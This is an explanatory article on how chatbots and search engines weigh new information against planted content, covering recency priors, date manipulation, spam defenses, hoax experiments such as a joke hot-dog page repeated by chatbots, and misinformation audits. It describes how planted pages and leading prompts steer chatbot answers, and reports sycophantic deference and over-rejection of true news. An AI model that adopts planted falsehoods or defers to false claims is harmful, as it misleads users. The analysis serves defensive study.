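# How AI systems should weigh new information against the risk that it was planted

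## Why does the age of information matter to an AI system?

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues by training on an enormous amount of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and a growing number of people ask them what they used to ask a search engine. A model's training ends before its release, so it doesn't cover later events, such as a government falling or a ferry company changing the time of its last sailing. Developers therefore give chatbots ways to read text written after the training. But anyone can write that text. A firm can publish a page that ranks its own product first, and a chatbot may pass the ranking on to people who never see the page.

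*Planted content* is text that someone publishes or edits to make an AI system or its users believe something. It may be true. For example, a restaurant owner who writes a page for chatbots to find has planted content, even if the opening hours on it are correct.

A *recency prior* is how much a claim's age raises or lowers a system's estimate that the claim is correct, before the system considers other evidence. A model that tends to favor the newer of two conflicting pages has a recency prior, whether or not its developer wrote or intended such a rule.

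### How new text reaches a model

Training is the slowest way for new information to reach an AI system. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists March 2013 to May 2026 as the dates when the company's crawler (a program that fetches web pages in bulk) collected material. Some data came in as late as 6 August 2026, and the model went on the EU market on 3 September. A page crawled in May therefore took three to four months to reach users. The gap was shorter for Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company was still crawling in July 2026 and released the model on 23 July, so the last pages reached users in about three weeks at most.

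The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Companies tend to state a date well before collection stopped, because people keep writing about an event for months afterward, which leaves the final weeks thinly covered. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026, three months before the last data arrived. Anthropic's developer page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". A model then stays in service for a long time. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, more than a year after its June 2026 cutoff. In November, Anthropic's *Models overview* still listed June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of the company's latest models.

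A single cutoff date also doesn't show how old much of a model's knowledge is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) took monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. A model predicts text best when it closely resembles its training text, so the best-predicted month shows which version the model has effectively learned. For the RedPajama models that month fell in 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. New web crawls contained a lot of old text, and the usual methods for removing duplicates missed near-copies, so new text in the training data has to compete with old copies of what it corrects. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests where a model's knowledge ends, found that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training.

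Retrieval is faster. The system fetches documents, usually through a web search, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The delay depends mostly on the search engine. Google tells site owners that crawling a new or changed page can take from a few days to a few weeks, but some pages appear much sooner. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes a page of his own that reached chatbot answers within 24 hours. Retrieval also helps only if the system runs a search. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that searching costs money and takes time, so automatic routing decides which questions get a search. A chatbot may therefore answer from training data that predates a page, even when the page is correct, current and already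 in the index.

The third route has no delay, because the model receives information as soon as a user pastes in an article or asserts something. Developers also use this route through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt stating that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. These events happened after the model's training data ended, and the passage includes an instruction not to deny them.

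What somebody types into a chat today can also become training data for next year's model. OpenAI may train on people's ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings, and Anthropic may train on Claude conversations if the user allows it.

### Four dates on one page

The age of a piece of information depends on which event you count from. Suppose a ferry company moves its last sailing from 21:00 to 19:30. A travel blogger writes a page about the change a week later and adds the new fares in May, and a crawler fetches a copy shortly afterwards.

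| Date | On the invented page | Can the author set it at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Event: when the timetable changed | 2 March 2026 | The author can write any date, but cannot change when the event happened |
| Publication date: the date the page gives, or a search engine assigns, for its appearance | 9 March 2026 | Yes, as displayed on the page |
| Last edit | 14 May 2026 | Yes: the author can edit without changing the date, or change the date without editing |
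| Collection date: when the crawler fetched its copy | 20 May 2026 | No: the crawler's own clock supplies it |

The collection date is the only one of the four that comes from somebody other than the author, and it proves only that the text existed by 20 May. The author could have written it that morning or ten years earlier. An author who knows when a crawler will visit can also choose what the page contains at that time.

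The dates that publishers put on web pages can be wrong, so search engines don't rely on them alone. Google encourages site owners to show a date on the page and repeat it in machine-readable fields for publication and modification. It then estimates the date itself from several factors, because any one of them can be wrong. It also asks site owners not to enter the date of the event that the page describes.

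Searches filtered by date still return many pages with later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and asked Google only for pages from before each question opened. A third of the 38,879 pages they fetched contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one contained the answer itself. (A language model scored the pages. Its scores exactly matched those of human judges on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.) One page had a "last updated" date in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Another was a 2016 article with its main text unchanged but a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. Later information appeared in 46% of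 pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, since older pages have had more time to be edited.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists the main reasons a page's date can mislead: silent updates, sidebars with current content, and search engines that don't reliably record when a page first appeared. These errors can happen without bad intent. For example, a system might see "14 May 2026" on a ferry timetable page and treat everything there as ten weeks newer than it is. But someone who wants to make an old timetable look current only has to change the date.

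### Two ways to be wrong

A system that meets a new claim can accept it or reject it. The claim may be a true report, or somebody may have planted a falsehood. (Planted content that happens to be true belongs in the first row of the table.)

| | System accepts the claim | System rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True report of something new** | Correct | **False denial** |
| **Planted falsehood** | **False adoption** | Correct |

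An AI system can accept a false claim it finds in a document (*false adoption*) or reject a true report of something new (*false denial*). ChatGPT and Google made the first error when they repeated as fact Germain's joke page, which ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. CJR recounts an example of the second, in which ChatGPT told users that the United States had not captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after it had.

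The tempting remedy is to make the system warier of everything new, or, after an embarrassing denial, more open to it. Some arithmetic shows why that disappoints. Let *e* be the odds that a claim is true on all the evidence except its age, and let *r* be a multiplier for being new, which is the recency prior expressed as a number. The system accepts a claim when *r* × *e* is greater than 1. Now suppose 100 new claims arrive, 60 true and 40 planted and false, spread like this (the figures are invented):

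| Odds from other evidence (*e*) | True | Planted and false |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 12 | 6 |
| ¼ to 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Below ¼ | 2 | 18 |

With *r* = 1, the system accepts the top two rows, making 10 false adoptions and 8 false denials. With *r* = ¼, new claims need four times the support, so false adoptions drop to 4 but false denials rise to 20. With *r* = 4, the system denies only 2 true claims but adopts 22 false ones. The multiplier affects every new claim equally, so it changes how much support a claim needs to be accepted but not how the new claims rank against each other.

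Existing models differ in how they trade off rejecting valid claims against accepting invalid ones. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested models on valid and invalid claims about cause and correlation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, rejected 60% of the valid claims at the test's simplest level, while other models did well on valid claims but accepted too many invalid ones.

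Training can also change how readily a model trusts the information it is given. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions: bare, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with irrelevant text. Misleading hints lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, including GPT-5.5, which fell from 96% to 86%. Training a small Llama model on the misleading versions alone taught it to distrust hints, so it resisted bad ones slightly better but its accuracy with correct ones collapsed. Training on all four versions in equal parts worked better. In a small Qwen model, it reduced the share of right answers that a misleading hint overturned from 35% to 16%, with no loss on the other three versions. The hints concerned science and arithmetic, not news, so it is unclear how well this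 carries over to dated claims.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that the internal components behind a model's deference to a user's false belief also matter for its useful revisions in response to new information. Weakening these components may remove both behaviours, which may explain why blunt fixes for deference do damage. They call for tests that measure the two behaviours together.

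Unlike the multiplier, better evidence reduces both kinds of error, because it changes the odds of each claim separately. If the ferry company's own timetable shows 19:30, the odds for the blogger's page go up, while a planted page's odds go down because the timetable doesn't list its invented sailing. True claims therefore move out of the table's lower rows and false ones out of the upper rows.

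Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) produced an effect of this kind in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, play American adults and rate from 1 to 7 how believable it found 40 true and 240 false claims about events after its training. Without help, its ratings averaged 4.03 for true claims and 3.25 for false ones. The researchers then briefed it on persuasion tactics that recur in about 215,000 fact-checked claims, and reminded it that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. The average rating rose to 4.69 for true claims and fell to 2.63 for false ones.

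When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the list of tactics without the reminder, belief in true claims fell but belief in false ones did not, so the model became worse at telling them apart. The gain also has limits. All the false claims in the experiment were machine-generated, and a planted page written in a flat tone would contain few tactics to spot.

### What newness tells a system

Contrary to the assumption in the example above, the age of information might itself be evidence, but it can count either for or against trusting that information.

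On 9 March the blogger's page about the ferry is correct, although it is new, almost no other page agrees with it, and every older page contradicts it. The older pages were correct until 2 March, which is their *validity boundary*, the date on which a once correct statement stops applying. A hoax about the ferry posted the same morning as the blogger's page would look much the same from outside.

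No one has yet had time to object to the hoax about ferry times. The ferry company might complain, passengers might turn up at the wrong hour and post about it, or a fact-checker might investigate, although, as Guo and colleagues note, fact-checks usually arrive after a claim has spread. A system can therefore infer very little from an absence of objections on the first day, and rather more after a month, provided people are checking the claim. In a data void, where people have written so little about a question that one new page can supply the whole answer, a month may pass without anyone who knows better reading that page.

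Whether an AI system should trust newer information more or less, and by how much, depends on the question. If a user asks when tonight's last ferry leaves, an old page is unreliable and the correct answer may exist only in recent text. If the user asks what year the ferry line opened, a page from last week that contradicts fifty years of local histories is probably wrong, unless it draws on new archival evidence. No single recency prior works for both questions, and whatever prior a developer picks, whoever plants a page can choose the date it displays.

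## How have search engines treated new pages?

Search engines had to decide how to treat new pages long before chatbots did. Their engineers built some systems that lift new pages and others that hold them down. Both affect which pages a chatbot retrieves. (Some AI systems also use a reranker, a model that reorders the search results, and it may have its own leaning toward new or old dates.)

### When does a search call for new pages?

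In 2007 Amit Singhal, a senior Google engineer, told colleagues that simply showing more new pages often made search results worse. His team had therefore built "query deserves freshness", a model to estimate whether the person searching wants new information. According to the New York Times report quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New York Times on Google "Tweaking Its Search Engine"*, the model checks whether news sites and blogs are writing about the topic and whether many people are searching for it, and Singhal thought the searches were the better guide.

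Google's *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011) describes three kinds of search that call for new pages: hot topics, recurring events (elections, match scores, company earnings), and subjects that change often without making news, such as car reviews. Other searches don't need new pages, since a recipe for tomato sauce can be years old and still be useful. The ranking change it announced altered at least one result in about 35% of searches, and an average user would have noticed the difference in 6–10% of searches.

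*Incorporating Recency in Network Search Using Machine Learning* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2011), a patent application by Yahoo researchers, describes the mechanism in more detail. The system compares current search activity with activity in earlier periods. If a query matches current activity much better, the system sends it to a ranking model trained to favor recent pages. "Hurricane Katrina" would have qualified in August 2005, but "President George Washington" would not. A search about an earthquake may need fresh pages for only a day, while one about an annual conference may need them for a year.

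This method misses some questions that need fresh answers. In a blog post on the group's paper *Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (2010), an engineer who had worked on the same problem at Ask.com and Bing pointed out that people look up stock prices at a steady rate and want a fresh answer every time. Searches for the time of tonight's last ferry are similar.

The classifier's prediction can also be uncertain. *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (2024) deals with this by making the results fresher in proportion to the probability that the user wants recent content, so an ambiguous query gets a mix of old and new pages. That resembles a recency prior that varies with the question. But the method estimates what the user wants, not whether a page is accurate, so a hoax about tonight's ferry would count as just as fresh as a true report.

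### How do you rank a page that nobody has linked to?

Search engines have traditionally judged pages by their links and clicks. Google's PageRank, for example, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. *Time is of the Essence* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) explains why these signals fail for new pages: few people have linked to them yet, and nobody can click on a result that the engine doesn't show. Searches about breaking events are also more likely to run into a data void, where little or no reliable information is available.

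The researchers looked for early evidence on Twitter. In five hours on 9 September 2009, users posted 1,069,309 web addresses. The team dropped any address that the same user had posted more than twice, which left 713,178, and then any address that only one user had posted, which left 63,184, or 5.9% of the original total. Most of the discarded pages they inspected were undesirable. For the remaining addresses, they used signals such as how many people had shared a page and how well connected those people were.

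Requiring a second user to share a page is a crude form of corroboration, because a spammer with two accounts can meet the requirement, while the blogger's correct page about the ferry fails until somebody else shares it.

### What can a page's history show?

At the end of 2003 Google engineers filed a patent application on using a page's past to rank it. Acharya, Cutts and colleagues (2005), in *Information retrieval based on historical data*, list many signals, including:

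- when the search engine first found the page, or first found a link to it
- how often the text changes, and by how much
- how quickly links to the page appear and disappear
- how suddenly the page rises in the rankings
- how far in advance the owner has paid for the domain name (the site's address), since spammers rarely keep one for more than a year.

They also warn that some ways of dating a page are "biased", meaning that people who want a better ranking can influence them.

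One formula in the application adjusts a page's link score for age:

*H* = *L* / log(*F* + 2)

Here *L* is the ordinary link score, *F* is the time since the page first appeared, and *H* is the adjusted score. The inventors compare a page that appeared yesterday and has 10 links with a ten-year-old page that has 100. If *L* is the number of links and *F* is in days, the formula cuts the older page's score from 10 times the newer page's to about 1.3 times. The inventors suggest that the new page might even deserve to rank higher, because it is gaining links faster.

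Search engines also treat a burst of links as a possible sign of spam. A legitimate page usually gains links slowly, although the site of the US Centers for Disease Control might gain many at once after an outbreak. To tell spam from legitimate interest, a search engine could look for mentions of the page in the news. It could also limit how fast a page rises in the rankings, with exceptions for government sites and pages that have ranked well for a long time. Such a limit would also delay legitimate new pages.

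The application doesn't reveal which of these ideas Google used, but it shows that the company's engineers saw early on that rapid growth could justify either promoting or demoting a page.

### How does trust spread from vetted sites?

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) observed that good sites seldom link to bad ones. If people vet a small number of sites by hand, a program can therefore follow links outward from those sites to estimate which others deserve trust.

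The researchers worked with 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. A program first picked out sites whose links led to many others. The researchers removed those missing from the major web directories, then one researcher inspected the top 1,250 and chose 178. Each had an identifiable organization in charge, such as a government body, university or company, which made the site less likely to deteriorate soon.

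The program then repeats this calculation 20 times:

*t* = *α* × *T* × *t* + (1 − *α*) × *d*

The list *t* holds every site's trust score. *T* divides each site's score equally among the sites it links to, *α* is 0.85, and *d* gives a fixed amount of trust to the vetted sites and none to any other. A vetted site with a score of 1 and two links passes 0.425 to each target. If one of those targets has no other source of trust and links to five more sites, it passes about 0.07 to each. Trust therefore shrinks with distance from the vetted sites, and a site that links to many others passes little to each.

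To test the method, the researchers sorted the sites into 20 groups by PageRank and into groups of the same sizes by TrustRank. Almost 20% of the sites they sampled from the second-highest PageRank group were bad, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. One of the researchers, who had learned to identify spam by watching professional spam hunters, judged the sites, so some bias is possible.

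The method cannot assess a site that no other site links to. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no such links, and all scored zero, whether honest or not. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this did little harm, because such sites ranked low anyway. A zero score matters more for a new event, because the only correct page about it may be on one of these sites.

### What does the leaked "hostAge" field prove?

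Internal documentation for Google Search that leaked in 2024 describes 14,014 attributes, according to iPullRank's *Secrets from the Algorithm*. One of them, hostAge, records when Google first saw any page on a site. Hobo Web's *There is no Sandbox* quotes its description: "These data are used in twiddler to sandbox fresh spam in serving time." This means that when Google answers a search, a twiddler (code that adjusts results after the main ranking) uses the date to keep new spam from ranking well.

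Some search optimization specialists took this as proof that Google holds back every new site, which Google had repeatedly denied. Ahrefs, which sells tools to such specialists, reads the field as a protection against spam. The wording favors that reading, because the stated target is "fresh spam", which suggests that a site has to look like spam as well as be new to be held back.

The leaked description of the field is good evidence that Google at some point recorded the age of sites and that its engineers meant to use it against spam. The description cannot show whether the code was running, how far it moved a site in the rankings, how long the effect lasted or whether Google has since removed it. Search Engine Roundtable quotes a similar caution, that calling the leaked attributes "ranking factors" would be imprecise.

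### How did spammers answer?

If a search engine rewards fresh pages, the easiest response is to put a new date on an old one, perhaps with a sentence edited. Acharya and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the text had changed, and giving little or no weight to changes to date tags, advertisements and navigation menus. That forces a spammer to rewrite more of the page, but language models have made rewriting easy, and a large edit doesn't make a page more accurate.

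Google's current spam policies have no entry on false dates, although the company reserves the right to act against practices it doesn't list. They do cover expired domains. When an organization stops paying for its domain name, a spammer can buy it and benefit from the links other sites still have to it, instead of waiting to build a history for a new domain. If Google applied hostAge exactly as the leaked description reads, the buyer would also get the old site's age.

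Acharya and colleagues suggested finding the date when a site's subject changed and ignoring or discounting links from before then. Google's policy forbids buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little or no value. One of its examples is casino content on a former elementary school's site. A detailed, readable page with one planted falsehood would be harder to recognize as a violation. Someone who buys an expired domain can also plant content in training data if a dataset still points to the old addresses.

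A spammer can also use the reputation of a site that is still running. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the other pages on its domain. This lets a newspaper's report rank within minutes, but it also gives spammers a reason to pay for space on respected sites. Google's site reputation policy therefore covers third-party content that a site hosts mainly so that the content benefits from the site's ranking. Google may penalize these pages by hand, except in results shown in the European Economic Area, where it may instead rank that part of the site separately.

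On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update added no new rules. The definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate these answers, but the policies don't cover other companies' chatbots. Most of the policies concern specific techniques, such as hidden text and bought links. A plainly written hoax on its author's own site may use none of these, so only the general definition could apply to it.

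### The United Airlines story of 2008

In September 2008, an old news story appeared with a new date, apparently by accident, and caused an airline's share price to fall by three quarters within two days.

United Airlines filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and came out of it in February 2006. A Chicago Tribune article about the filing was still on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account of how the story resurfaced. At 1:17 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September, Google's crawler fetched the newspaper's business page and found no sign of the article. Nineteen minutes later, the page had a new link to it under "Popular Stories", which the crawler followed. The article had no date of its own, but the top of the page showed the current date, so Google News indexed it as new. The first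 reader arrived from Google News three minutes later.

Tribune, the newspaper's owner, said that one visit to the article was enough to set off the chain, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Single Web Hit Led to UAL Glitch, Tribune Says*. Tribune also said that Google's crawler had fetched the article from the same address many times, most recently the week before. Cohen's account says that Google News first crawled it that night. Both could be true if Google News didn't check the main crawler's records.

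The mistake did no damage for about 33 hours, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Then, on Monday morning, an employee of Income Securities Advisors, a Florida investment newsletter, ran the firm's routine search for "bankruptcy" and "2008". The United article was the top result, ABC7 New York reported. The article mentioned a filing on Monday, without a date. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, a current item about Hurricane Ike on the same page also reassured the employee.

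The employee posted a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals traders use worldwide. United's shares fell from nearly $12.50 to $3. The Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008) reports that the shares traded sharply lower for about 13 minutes before trading was halted for about 90 minutes. The shares then recovered nearly all of their early losses, but slipped again with other airline stocks and were down 11% around noon.

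The page offered plenty of clues that the article was old. Out-Law News quotes Tribune's complaint that the article's contents clearly pointed to 2002 and that the readers' comments below it carried dates from that year. But each person or program in the chain relied on the one before. Google News relied on the newspaper's page, the newsletter relied on Google's result, and traders relied on Bloomberg's headline.

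### Which protections depend on the page, and which on the site?

The United article was old news on an established site, while the blogger's ferry page was real news on a site that few people know. The protections search engineers devised would treat them very differently.

| Protection | What it examines | Old United article | New, correct ferry page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date when the engine first saw the text | Page | Catches it, if the engine checks its earlier copies | Confirms that the page is new |
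| Amount of text changed | Page | Catches it, because the article itself is the same | Has no earlier version to compare |
| Limit on how fast a page can rise | Page, with exceptions for established sites | May exempt it | Delays it |
| TrustRank | Site | Lets it through, if trusted sites link to the newspaper | Gives it no trust until a trusted site links to the blog |
| Site age, as in hostAge | Site | Lets it through | May hold it back if the blog is new and resembles spam |
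| Presumption that new pages match their site | Site | Favors it | Depends on the blog's other pages |

A site's history is hard to fake, so these protections work well against a stranger who has just set up a site. They fail when a trusted site makes a mistake or when somebody buys or borrows its reputation, and they put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Checks on the page itself can expose old text with a new date, but they can't settle whether a new claim is true. In United's case, the company had to do that by telling Bloomberg the report was wrong after seeing the headline.

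## How quickly does a newly published falsehood reach chatbot answers?

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little work it takes to get a false statement into chatbots' answers. Lily Ray, a search optimization specialist, had told him that companies were doing this by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain posted a joke page, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal site, which gets little traffic. It reported the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked him above some real colleagues, who had given permission, and some he had made up. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the page took 20 minutes to write. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim as fact, though Anthropic's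 Claude did not repeat it.

Germain also wrote a page about which traffic police are best at hula-hooping. During Scientific American's interview with him, the host searched Google for the topic, and the AI Overview listed officers Germain had invented, such as a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

So an obscure page can reach the users of major products within a day. But two joke pages can't show how often planted content succeeds, and nobody had any reason to contradict these. Claude's result is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have read the page and distrusted it, or its search may never have returned the page. If the search missed it, Claude could still repeat the next hoax.

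### Data voids

Both of Germain's subjects were data voids, since almost nobody else had written about them. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for the hot-dog topic is a flat line. Comparing sources doesn't help a chatbot in a data void, because the only relevant source is the hoax.

A void can also close quickly. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, read about the test and published her own page, which named her the winner of a later contest in Paris. The AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks the main reason is that other pages about his contest existed by then, including some blog posts and his own BBC article, which said the contest was invented but still repeated the claim. If he is right, a debunking helped protect the original falsehood from a rival. In this case, the amount of text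 behind a claim seems to have mattered more than its date.

An invented news event can create a temporary data void, because the inventor's pages may be the only ones about it until reporters or fact-checkers respond. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes chatbots "stumbling into data voids where only the malign actors offer information" in a report quoted by TechBriefly (2025). A void about hot dogs may last for years, but one about a supposed military strike usually closes once journalists look into it, so anyone who wants to fill it has to publish early.

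Planted content can also succeed where plenty of other pages exist. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post in which the company ranked itself first.

### What happened when chatbots stopped declining to answer?

NewsGuard regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims spreading in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two.

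| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated nearly twice as many falsehoods, but they also debunked more. In 2024 they often declined to discuss the news, sometimes because the events came after their knowledge cutoff. A year later they answered every prompt. Non-answers fell from 31% of responses to zero, while false claims rose by about 17 percentage points and debunkings by about 14. NewsGuard's (2025) press release also gives a broader failure rate, which counts non-answers as failures and fell from 49% to 35%. Which measure matters more depends on what users do next, because those who get a confident falsehood may not look elsewhere, as they would know to do if they got no answer.

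According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that chatbots had become more likely to amplify falsehoods during breaking news, and that they sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations. NewsGuard blames web search, which led chatbots to draw on little-read websites, social media posts and AI-generated content farms, and to treat them as credible.

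This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Companies replaced their models during the year, and NewsGuard used different claims each time. Asking the same chatbot the same questions with search on and off would be a better test.

### Three prompt styles and ten claims

NewsGuard's audit in August 2025 used ten false claims and put each one to the chatbots in three ways. Suppose the false claim is that a ferry company has cancelled its evening sailings. The prompts might look like this:

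- **Neutral:** Has the ferry company cancelled its evening sailings?
- **Leading:** Why did the ferry company cancel its evening sailings?
- **Malicious:** Write a news report announcing that the ferry company has cancelled its evening sailings.

A chatbot that complies with the malicious prompt has produced a falsehood on request, which is weak evidence of whether it would mislead somebody who asked in good faith. A leading prompt puts the falsehood in the question, so a chatbot can fail without having found an unreliable page. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mixture on the grounds that real users include people with fixed assumptions and propagandists. That is a fair reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but the combined rate doesn't measure how likely an ordinary question is to get a false answer.

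Each chatbot gave 30 answers, covering ten claims in three prompt styles, so a single answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. Euronews (2025) reports false-claim rates for August 2025 ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. Claude's 10% is 3 answers out of 30. Even if the answers were independent, which they aren't because three prompts share each claim, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The largest change was at Perplexity, an AI search service, which went from no false claims in 2024 to 46% in 2025, a rise that is harder to attribute to chance.

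In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten new false claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The rate was 35% in August 2025, but with so few claims, an easier set could account for the drop. The May 2026 edition also covers 11 chatbots and ten claims, but its public summary doesn't include a failure rate.

These audits test chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that denied every recent report, true or not, would get a perfect score. The audits therefore measure only false adoption, and a company that trained its chatbot to do well on them could increase false denial without anyone noticing.

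### Why did NPR get a more encouraging result?

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested the six chatbots that Americans use most. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June, all six corrected the question. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

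NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. A chatbot failed if its answer didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and the chatbots still failed less often. AI summaries in search engines did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims for which they appeared. In most cases, chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used their sources.

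NPR's result is fairly close to those of NewsGuard's own audits, although it sounds very different. About a quarter of answers failed in NPR's test, compared with more than 28% in NewsGuard's January audit. NPR also marked more strictly, counting muddled answers as failures. For example, Meta AI presented a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a real magazine story, and only mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

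| | NewsGuard, August 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 on topics in the news | 15 spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies |
| Age of claims when tested | Spreading that month | From recent to about seven months |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral and leading |
| Chatbots | 10 | 6 |
| Result | Repeated 35% | Failed to debunk about 25% |

The age of the claims probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread and warns that anyone who repeats its audits weeks later will get different answers, because chatbots start to cite the debunkings. By the time of NPR's test, NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all 15 claims, and some claims had been around since December.

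But the two tests differ in too many other ways to say how much age matters. Dropping the malicious prompts and leaving out less popular chatbots such as Pi, which had the worst score in 2025, would each lower the failure rate. The models were also almost a year newer. The monastery claim was only about a month old when every chatbot got it right, perhaps because the shelling of a World Heritage Site attracts many reporters. The amount of reliable text about a claim may matter more than the claim's age, although the two usually increase together.

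Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection has some merit, since the audit measures what happens when people ask about propaganda, not how often they do. But the rarity of a question is less reassuring when content is planted, because someone who wants to exploit a gap in coverage will pick a rare question.

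### Before and after a fact-check

To isolate the effect of time, researchers need to ask the same chatbot the same question twice. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) came close to doing this. From February 2026, its staff asked several chatbots neutral questions about false claims and fake images just before publishing fact-checks of them. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. When they asked again days later, some chatbots answered correctly, often citing the new fact-check, but others were still wrong.

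The 39 errors are a count, not a failure rate, so they can't be compared with NewsGuard's or NPR's percentages. The repeat questions are more informative. They suggest that a correction can reach a chatbot within days, about as quickly as Germain's hoax did, but that a chatbot won't necessarily find or use every correction that is published. If a falsehood spreads on Monday and the first fact-check appears on Thursday, a chatbot that searches for more sources during those three days may find only more copies of the falsehood.

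Some of the change between two tests may be due to chance. In a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the answers sometimes changed from one day to the next, and some presented outdated rules or figures as current. If a chatbot is wrong before a fact-check and right afterward, the fact-check may have improved its answer, or the answer may have changed by chance. Asking the question several times both before and after the fact-check would help distinguish these explanations.

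Companies also fix individual answers after journalists report them. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft, and Google said it had already updated some responses. Someone who repeated NPR's exact questions today would see an improvement that might not extend to new false claims.

The quality of the evidence seems to matter more than the ability to search for it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports on a test of 15 models, using more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Giving the models selected, high-quality evidence helped more than web search or extra reasoning. Most of the claims were old, however, and such evidence may not exist on the first day of a hoax.

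### How well do chatbots pick up true news?

A chatbot could avoid most new falsehoods by ignoring new pages, but it would also miss real news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how well six chatbots learned of real events. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages, asking about details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quote. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers to the resulting 2,100 questions.

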